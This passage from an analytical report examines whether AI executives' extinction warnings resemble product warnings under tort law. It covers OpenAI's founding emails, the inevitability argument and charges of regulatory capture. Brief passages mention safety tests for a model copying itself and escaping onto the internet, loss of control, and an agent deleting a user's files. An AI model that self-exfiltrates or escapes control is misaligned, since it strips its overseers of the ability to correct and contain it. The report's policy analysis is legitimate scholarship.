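Borel and Cipollone both kept using something they believed was bad for them, yet one jury found that Borel had not accepted the risk, while another put most of the responsibility on Cipollone. The comparison is rough because the cases arose in different states under different rules. But it shows that the outcome can depend heavily on whether people knew a product might kill them or only that it was unhealthy.

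### A label without a warning

The most recent major dispute over labels concerns a company that gave no cancer warning. John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He sued its maker, Monsanto, in Missouri in 2019 for failing to warn of cancer on the label. A jury awarded him $1.25 million on that claim but rejected his claims about the product's design and the company's negligence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*.

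Scientific bodies disagree about glyphosate, the chemical in the version of Roundup he used. The US Environmental Protection Agency has consistently found it unlikely to cause cancer in humans and approved the label without a cancer warning. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen.

On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. A manufacturer must use the approved label and cannot change it without the agency's permission, so a state verdict that faulted Monsanto for leaving out a cancer warning would, in effect, have imposed a different requirement. Joshua Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that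 Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She argued that the federal requirement was the continuing ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that the agency's approval does not permanently settle whether a label complies. The Court reversed the Missouri court's judgment and sent the case back. Hjelmaas expects the ruling to defeat the main claim in thousands of other Roundup lawsuits.

There is a good argument for the majority's rule, since it would be unfair to punish a company for omitting words it had no legal power to add on its own. But the company could have asked the agency for permission, and the ruling protects it whether or not users ever learn of a possible danger. Bayer, which owns Monsanto, had also lobbied state legislatures for laws giving manufacturers similar protection. Most of those bills stalled, according to Balls & Strikes, a website that comments on the courts.

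### Safer designs and people who never chose the product

Even a full and timely warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow, stated this rule in its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer who can reasonably design a danger out of a product must generally do so, rather than leave a significant risk and warn about it. Warnings may not reach everyone, and people who see them may be distracted or disinclined to obey.

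The institute illustrates the rule with a worker who loses his balance on the back step of a moving garbage truck and catches his foot in the machinery. The truck carries a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. He can still argue that the truck needed a guard, because no warning can stop a person from slipping. If the manufacturer had no reasonable way to make the truck safer, an adequate warning would normally be enough.

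A warning also does not settle whether a company should sell the product at all. In Borel's case the court treated that as a separate question, which depends on whether the product's usefulness outweighs its danger. The court reasoned that a product could pass that test and still be unreasonably dangerous without a proper warning, because users have a right to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk.

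That reason does not apply to bystanders, who have made no such decision. Borel's clothes were so dusty after work that he could barely pick them up without shaking dust loose. A label on a package of insulation would not have helped anyone who breathed that dust at his home, just as a warning on a cigarette pack does not mean that a smoker's children have accepted the smoke.

Courts have recognized the difference between buyers and bystanders. In Elmore v. American Motors (1969), an allegedly defective car had swerved into another car. The California Supreme Court allowed the people in the other car to sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders should, if anything, have more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a more reputable maker.

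### Warnings that AI executives volunteer

Cigarette companies printed a warning that Congress had written. The heads of AI companies choose their own words, many of them more alarming than anything on a cigarette pack, and no statute gives them immunity in return. Their warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity than a compulsory label. Immunity was the tobacco companies' strongest protection, and AI companies could gain it if Congress required them to publish a standard statement of risk and barred states from demanding more. The wording of any such proposal would be worth reading closely, because the 1965 cigarette law required a much weaker statement than regulators had wanted.

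Volunteering a warning can even make a company easier to sue. The asbestos manufacturers could at least try to argue that they had not foreseen the danger. That argument would be harder for an AI company whose chief executive has spent years warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Still, a general warning about the technology does not prove that the company foresaw a particular failure in a particular model. It is a further question whether going ahead after such a warning is reckless. Securities law treats warnings to investors separately.

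Assumption of risk arguably applies to a programmer who lets an AI agent run on his own computer after reading that it may delete files. It does not apply to a patient whose hospital loses its records when a stranger uses the same model to attack the network, and nearly all the catastrophes that executives describe are of this second kind. Even a person who uses a chatbot every day does not thereby accept the risk that somebody else will use one to design a pathogen, and giving up the chatbot would not protect him. Borel could have left his trade if he had known the truth, but nobody could avoid an AI catastrophe that way. Knowledge of the danger would therefore not be enough to satisfy the traditional legal defense.

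By the standards applied to asbestos labels, the executives' warnings do well on gravity, since the word "extinction" leaves no doubt about how bad the outcome would be. They are much less clear about how likely it is, because the published probabilities vary and refer to different events. Telling someone that AI might kill everyone protects him no more than telling an insulation worker not to breathe the dust, so the warnings are nearly useless as advice to individuals.

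An executive could fairly reply that he is addressing voters and governments, because he wants them to act in ways that a single consumer cannot. His warning would then resemble Szilard's petition more than a label on a package, and the right test would be whether it gives the public enough information, early enough, to change what the companies do. This seems to me the best answer to the comparison with tobacco, but an executive who relies on it loses the legal protection, because people do not accept a danger just by hearing a call for regulation.

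The rule about safer design would also matter if courts treat AI models as products. A company that could cheaply stop its model from helping people make biological weapons could not excuse itself by having warned about bioterrorism. Loss of control is a harder case, because the company might say that nobody yet knows a reliable safeguard. An adequate warning normally suffices when no reasonable alternative design exists, but that rule works best for users who can decline the product. For everyone else, the company would still have to defend releasing the model at all, with evidence that the benefits justified the danger.

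## OpenAI's founding and the claim that someone will build it anyway

Before he had an AI company, Sam Altman warned that AI might wipe out humanity. In February 2015, while running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and wrote that people might not be able to survive its development. He thought the machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile, and that it might take resources they need while pursuing some other goal. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.

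In a second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, Altman proposed that every government regulate the technology. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, they might have to work on computers cut off from any network, and a person would have to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. Some people worried that regulation would drive the work abroad, but he doubted that a little regulation would erase American companies' "huge head start". He thanked the readers of his drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

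According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Elon Musk had already called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and given $10 million to study the danger. Fortune (2026) reports that he later testified that his fears crystallized in 2015, when Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that remark.

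Altman could also be breezy about the danger. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes him telling a June 2015 conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

### What the founders wrote to each other

The founders' emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024. He complained that they had turned the original nonprofit into a profit-making company. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge agreed, and the jury did not decide whether his complaint was justified, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. Readers can still use the emails to compare what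 the founders said privately and publicly, although each side had reasons to publish the ones that helped it.

On May 25, 2015, three months after his first blog post, Altman told Musk he had been wondering if anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not", he wrote, in a message that Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. He also promised to support all regulation. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

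Musk's and Altman's private emails suggest that both men believed their public statements about the danger. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* includes a February 2016 message in which Musk wrote that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In November 2015, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI could release any technology that might endanger humanity. He wrote this in an email about legal paperwork, where it had no publicity value.

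They were less open about their strategy. Altman had publicly urged people to agree on regulation quickly, but in June 2015 he proposed holding back a letter on the subject until the new laboratory was under way. He would then release it with a message saying that "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed. Altman expected more people to support the letter by then, so the delay may have been good tactics for someone who wanted regulation. It also meant that the letter would come out after he had become one of the people to be regulated.

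OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would spread AI's benefits as widely as possible, and its founders praised the sharing of research. Critics saw a contradiction in this. The blog essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) told a parable in which leaders mail instructions for a cheap nuclear bomb to every household so that no one country can monopolize it, and everybody dies. When someone sent Elon Musk the essay, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

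Two months later Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared an answer for Wired acknowledging that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology. The founders were therefore willing to disclose the plan, but the answer did not mention recruitment. By this report's definitions, they were sincere about openness but not fully candid about it.

In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote a frank email to Musk and Altman. They feared that Musk's terms for a new company would give him absolute control over AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people in all areas). They asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and admitted that the prospect of financial return had driven their own decisions. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019, and Musk started his rival company, xAI, in 2023, according to OpenAI's timeline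 (2024).

### Hedley's coalition

One employee did propose an alternative to racing. In 2017 Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired the former public-interest lawyer Page Hedley as its policy and ethics adviser. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, quoted in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), Hedley showed executives how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One possibility was to build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

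Brockman reportedly had a different idea, which staff called the "countries plan". OpenAI would play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's safest move leaves everyone worse off. Every nation would have to fund OpenAI because not funding it would become dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*.

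OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had at most batted around high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and Hedley is recalling a conversation from nine years earlier, so their accounts warrant some caution. But The New Yorker says it also reviewed documents from the time, and OpenAI disputes how serious the talks were more than whether they took place.

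Nobody knows whether Hedley's coalition would have worked. There were far fewer serious competitors in 2017 than there are now, and Amodei was telling an interviewer that he hoped the laboratories could cooperate. If Hedley's memory is accurate, at least one of OpenAI's leaders judged the proposal by whether it would help him win the race it was meant to prevent.

### The argument in Altman's email

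Altman's email contains the core of the inevitability argument. Written out in full, with the steps that people usually leave unstated, it runs:

1. Someone will build superhuman AI whatever this company does.
2. If this company joins in, the technology will arrive no sooner and be no more dangerous.
3. Taking part in something harmful is not wrong if the harm would be just as great without you.
4. Therefore it is not wrong for this company to build it.

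Altman never stated the second premise, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his email. He wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first, so he must have thought a new laboratory could change who did. A laboratory strong enough to beat Google is probably also strong enough to make Google hurry. He could answer that a better winner would make the technology safer, but that is the responsible-builder argument, which needs separate evidence.

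The first premise is stronger than anything Altman wrote. His answer was "almost definitely", and the "almost" matters when the stakes are this high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of someone building superhuman AI is 90 percent if a company stays out and 92 percent if it joins, and that such an AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Joining then adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which in a world of eight billion people is an expected loss of 16 million lives. The company might outweigh this by making the technology safer or by bringing large benefits, but it could no longer say that its choice made no difference.

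Altman also asked whether anyone could stop AI for good, but people may be able to delay for ten years a technology that nobody can stop forever. His own views in 2015 implied that a delay would have been valuable. He thought that safety required a huge amount of research, almost entirely separate from the work then making AI more capable, so slowing that work would have given safety research time to catch up. He expected the builders to be a well-funded group, probably involving American companies, whose investors would not want to break major laws. Governments can regulate such a group. The premise that someone would build AI anyway was weaker in 2015 than it is now, when many more companies have the money and skill to continue.

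### Whether one more competitor changes the timing

OpenAI's founders behaved as though a single laboratory could make a large difference. Sutskever wrote in 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because key ideas were missing, and that powerful ideas came from top people. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he asked Musk to let him raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In July 2017 Sutskever said OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips for training AI, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

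Hiring a researcher away from Google does not by itself speed up the field, since she would have worked on AI anyway. New money has more effect, because it pays for experiments that nobody would otherwise have run and can frighten the leading company into spending more too. It is very hard to estimate how much sooner AI arrived because of OpenAI, but if OpenAI made no difference, its founders misjudged the importance of nearly everything they were doing.

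Defending Anthropic's strategy in November 2026, Amodei wrote that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good practices, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the trade is worthwhile, but making it means weighing a downside that the inevitability argument was supposed to rule out.

Companies that enter the race also become the rivals that later entrants cite as a reason to join. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they feared Google. Amodei worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and Musk left OpenAI and later started xAI. So three of the four companies whose leaders have issued the best-known warnings trace back to an email about keeping Google from building advanced AI first. Any one of these companies may be right that someone else will build it anyway, but the claim is false for the group as a whole, because the rivals each company points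 to are largely the others in the group.

### Whether "someone else would" is an excuse

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the third premise in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better not to pursue this research, but correctly points out that somebody else will take the job if he refuses it. Glover noted that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or supervising a gas chamber, since there is always another applicant for those jobs too.

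Politicians have defended arms exports in the same way, claiming that a sale leaves an oppressive regime's victims no worse off than they would have been without it. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument and argues that it often fails to justify the sale.

Glover partly accepted the excuse. He judged acts by their consequences, and he accepted that an act which changes nothing, once every side effect is counted, is not wrong. But he objected that people claim to make no difference when they make a small one. He described a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home believing that he has hurt nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover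 concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. Ten companies that each speed up a dangerous technology by an imperceptible amount would be in the same position.

He also listed consequences that the weapons scientist overlooks. By refusing, the scientist could do more useful work and might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. If he accepts, he can still campaign against such weapons, but less effectively, because people will think him a hypocrite. The last point applies closely to an AI executive who warns about his own products, since listeners who know he is building them have a reason to discount his warnings.

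Glover admitted that an obscure scientist with a family to feed might have too little influence for any of this to matter. But he thought people would pay attention if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell refused to do the work. In 2015, Musk and Altman were much closer to Russell's position. A public announcement that they considered the technology too dangerous to build would have been news.

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a chemical warfare laboratory. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he declines, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. A utilitarian, who wants the best overall results, should tell George that he obviously ought to accept. Williams objected that judging only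 by consequences leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", as opposed to what other people do.

Glover replied that a person who refuses in order to keep his own hands clean, when his refusal makes things worse for others, may be thinking too much about his own virtue. If Glover is right, a person worried about AI might be obliged to build it.

But even by Glover's standard, OpenAI's founders had a weaker case than George. George needs the salary, and the post he would fill already exists. He would also work more slowly than his replacement, which is the main reason to think his taking the job might help. Altman and Musk were rich, and they created a new laboratory that they intended to win.

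### Google and China

Defenders of the companies reply that the competitors are real, whatever philosophers think of the excuse. In 2015 Google already owned DeepMind and showed no sign of stopping. Two years later Sutskever estimated that Google's other AI group, Google Brain, had about 100,000 graphics chips, against OpenAI's 600. In July 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Fortune (2024) reports Altman's warning that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to hand over user data and develop new cyberweapons themselves. Amodei has described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. If one American company closed, all of this would still be true, and most of its employees would go to work for its competitors.

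This is a strong reply to the idea that a single company could end the danger by quitting. It does less to show that racing is the right response. Altman's 2015 post acknowledged foreign competition but still recommended regulation, because he thought the American lead was large enough to allow it. Hedley had the same fear of an arms race and proposed a coalition in response. In 2024 Altman also called for a coalition, led by the United States, but he wanted it to stay ahead and to build much more computing infrastructure.

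A company can also exaggerate the threat from its rivals. Landymore, summarizing The New Yorker's reporting in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, writes that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When asked for his source, Altman said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

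Responding to China's 2017 plan, Musk wrote to Brockman and Sutskever that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". If he was right, OpenAI's own research would help the rival whose progress was supposed to justify that research.

### "Turbulent and inevitable"

In a January 2026 essay that Axios previewed, Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which leaves out who is handing it over, although Anthropic is one of the companies doing so. Amodei was not hiding this, because elsewhere in the essay he named AI companies as a danger and said that it was awkward for him to do so. Still, his phrasing makes a series of decisions by a few companies sound like something nobody controls.

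Rewriting such wording to name the person or company doing the action can help show whether it describes a real constraint. In November 2026, for example, Amodei claimed that a pause is infeasible. "Anthropic cannot make Chinese laboratories stop" is true, but "Anthropic cannot stop" is false on his own account, since he has named a condition under which it would. "The world's governments cannot agree to a pause" is a political forecast that may be correct. He also called a pause undesirable, which is a judgment about what people should want, and one he would hardly have needed to argue for if he thought a pause truly impossible.

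The claim that someone will build it anyway is also more believable from a speaker who has tried to change the conditions that make it true. Amodei has done more here than OpenAI's founders did in 2015. He has asked for laws limiting how fast companies may let AI improve itself and for coordination with China on safety, both of which imply that people can choose the pace of development. But lawmakers and rival companies also hear him call a pause infeasible, and those who believe him have less reason to attempt one.

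## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2015 Sam Altman planned to delay a public letter on AI regulation until his new laboratory, OpenAI, was under way. On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he asked for regulation before a US Senate subcommittee. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Critics pointed to the testimony and the statement and accused him of frightening lawmakers into protecting his company from competitors.

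### What Altman asked the Senate to do

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing AI models above a certain level of capability. He was more definite in person. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator John Kennedy demanded two or three specific reforms, and Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke licenses. He also wanted safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts.

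Altman said the license was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023. A system might need one if, for example, it could manipulate what people believe or do, or help someone create a new biological agent. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to download and modify.

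Altman was less forthcoming about how bad the danger might be. He never mentioned extinction in his written testimony, where his strongest language concerned capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security". At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

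Someone exaggerating the danger to win a licensing law would probably have used that opening, so the exchange is evidence against the crudest version of the capture charge. It is also a lapse of candor, because the senators were deciding how seriously to take the technology, and Altman played down a fear that he put his name to two weeks later.

### How a license could shut out rivals

Marcus agreed with Altman that the country needed an agency, but warned of regulatory capture. He said the government might appear to act while imposing burdens that only big companies could carry.

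The simplest way licensing can favor large companies is through fixed costs. If the tests, audits and lawyers for one licensed model cost $20 million, that is 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. The smaller company also has to survive months of waiting for approval, and investors may decide not to fund it.

Open-source developers would have a harder problem than cost, because once they put a model on the internet, they cannot recall the copies if the agency withdraws the license, or see what people do with them. In his written testimony, Altman explained that OpenAI offered its most capable models only through its own services, partly to watch for misuse and partly to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI could easily follow a safety rule based on that practice, but an open-source rival could not follow it at all.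 The rule might still be a good one, since a model that can help make a pathogen is more dangerous if nobody can withdraw it. But OpenAI would have both safety and commercial reasons to support the rule, so an observer could infer little about the company's motive from its support.

AI companies also have the advantage of expertise. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, predicted that they would "run circles" around an agency without enough scientists of its own. Regulators who lack scientists tend to rely on the companies for advice and staff. When Kennedy asked who could run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations.

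Altman's threshold would address much of this if it stayed well above what small companies build, but it might not. He told the senators that the easiest threshold to write would be an amount of computing power. A fixed amount gets cheaper every year, so a rule that covers three companies at first may cover dozens later. A threshold based on a model's ability to persuade could cover even fairly modest models. Not every large company welcomed licensing, however. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, resisted the idea of a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. But IBM was not a leader in frontier models and probably had less to gain.

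### Twenty-two words and their first critics

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by that day, including Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of the three leading laboratories. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. A later tally by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, includes other company leaders, such as Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI.

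The organizers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it, which is a good reason for keeping the text short. But the sentence includes no probability, no proposed law and no indication of who should act. That March, signatories of an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the letter. Musk did, and he announced xAI in July. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that none of the executives who signed the letter kept to the pause. One could reasonably fear extinction and still think a pause unworkable, but the heads of the three laboratories signed only the document that required nothing of them.

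Critics responded within hours. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept releasing and improving a technology that frightened them, since AI, unlike a tsunami, is not a natural disaster. Goudarzi also quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Dylan Baker, an engineer at a research institute that studies AI's present harms, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signers were bluffing, like a man in a bar who shouts "hold me back!", but he told the magazine that most of them meant well.

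### What OpenAI asked for when a law was close

A company's requests are better evidence of its motives when a government might grant them. Three weeks after the statement, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that Time had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, an earlier model, "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The company also opposed an amendment that would have classed AI systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work.

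The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left that amendment out. It gave powerful general-purpose models their own category with fewer duties, which OpenAI supported. In May, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman had told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he soon said it had no plans to leave. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, complained that OpenAI asked politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but objected as soon as anyone proposed making those measures the legal minimum.

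The dates weaken the accusation of hypocrisy. OpenAI wrote its paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before Altman went to the Senate. OpenAI also said European policymakers had asked for its views. Someone can consistently believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a much stronger model might not be, which is close to what Altman told the senators. Still, OpenAI asked for lighter rules in Brussels, where legislators were about to impose some, and later for heavier rules in Washington, where Congress had barely begun work on any.

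Altman's position in Washington then changed. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*), Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous". When another senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said that it was not and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned "more about how the world works". The other three witnesses agreed that the government's standards institute should set standards for AI. Altman said, "I don't think we need it", but that it could help. Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier.

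Cruz asked a leading question, and a license for a handful of extremely capable models is much narrower than what he described. But a license to release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not tell the committee that he still wanted one.

This reversal is awkward for both Altman and his critics. If OpenAI had wanted licensing as a barrier against competitors, it would have had good reason to keep asking for it, since ChatGPT now had more than 500 million weekly users and a large lead to protect. Altman should also have pressed harder for licensing as the models improved if he thought it was necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The record fits better with the view that his request was sincere enough but easy for him to make, and that he dropped it when it lost political support. It is also possible that, as Altman says, he changed his mind about how badly regulation can go wrong.

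By September 2026, Altman was using his critics' argument himself. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he condemned "doomerism" in the service of power or control. He also praised a voluntary government review of OpenAI's next model and said he had expected Congress to create a basic framework after his first testimony.

### Anthropic's record in California and the quarrel with Sacks

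California's legislature came closer than Congress to imposing binding rules. Senate Bill 1047, from 2024, would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue those developers over catastrophic harm. Musk supported the bill, while Google, OpenAI and Meta fought it, as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete.

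Anthropic took a position in between. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and to penalize companies after a disaster rather than for poor precautions beforehand, because it thought safety methods were still too immature to write into law. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

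A company that hoped to use fear to win regulation that would keep out competitors would not have asked legislators to remove the regulator. But the request is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's warnings, since penalties imposed after a disaster are of little use if the disaster is human extinction or anything near it.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed that month. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic already did much of this voluntarily, so complying would require few changes. Dave Karpf objects to this pattern, in which Anthropic asks the government to make everyone adopt Anthropic's practices.

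In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Amodei published a reply a week later. He noted that SB 53's main duties don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic would gain nothing by harming startups because they are among its most important customers. He said that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He also described Anthropic's approach as "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", a line that the Future of Life Institute quotes.

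Amodei has the stronger argument about startups, because the law exempts them. His answer to Karpf's objection is weaker, because SB 53 does bind Anthropic's largest competitors, some of which published less about safety. Sacks was not neutral either, since he had spent years investing in startups. The quarrel also hurt Anthropic. It had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that many in the administration favored, and a company interested only in profit would have hesitated to antagonize the White House.

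### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

Unlike Sacks, Bender thinks talk of extinction helps companies avoid rules rather than obtain them. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, develops this idea, observing that official documents on AI from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the language of the extinction statement, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

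Although the order of events is suggestive, the lobbying records indicate that OpenAI got the change it wanted in the AI Act more simply, by arguing that its product was not very dangerous. It made that argument long before the extinction statement.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the distraction argument largely unsupported. The argument requires that talk of extinction increases investment, lets executives dominate policy, and turns the attention of both companies and legislators to the future. They reply that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that politicians kept passing laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Newsom, for instance, signed several such bills in the same season that he vetoed SB 1047. They grant that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data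 may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not outsiders to the dispute. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue instead that stories about existential risk push governments toward speculative long-term dangers. But their evidence is a close reading of three manifestos, which cannot show what governments did.

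In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence that the public can hold both worries at once. It doesn't show whether a legislative committee with time for only one bill would neglect immediate harms, and nobody has tested that experimentally.

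### Evidence that the worry is real

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that every version of the corporate-plot theory is clearly false, partly because people without AI companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Seventy-two percent thought AI safety research deserved higher priority.

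The question is broader than extinction, because it also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. In the group's previous survey, from 2023, the share of researchers who put the chance at 10 percent or more ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on how the question was phrased. Even the lower figure is far too high to blame on the salesmanship of three or four executives. Alexander adds that Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for founding modern AI, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

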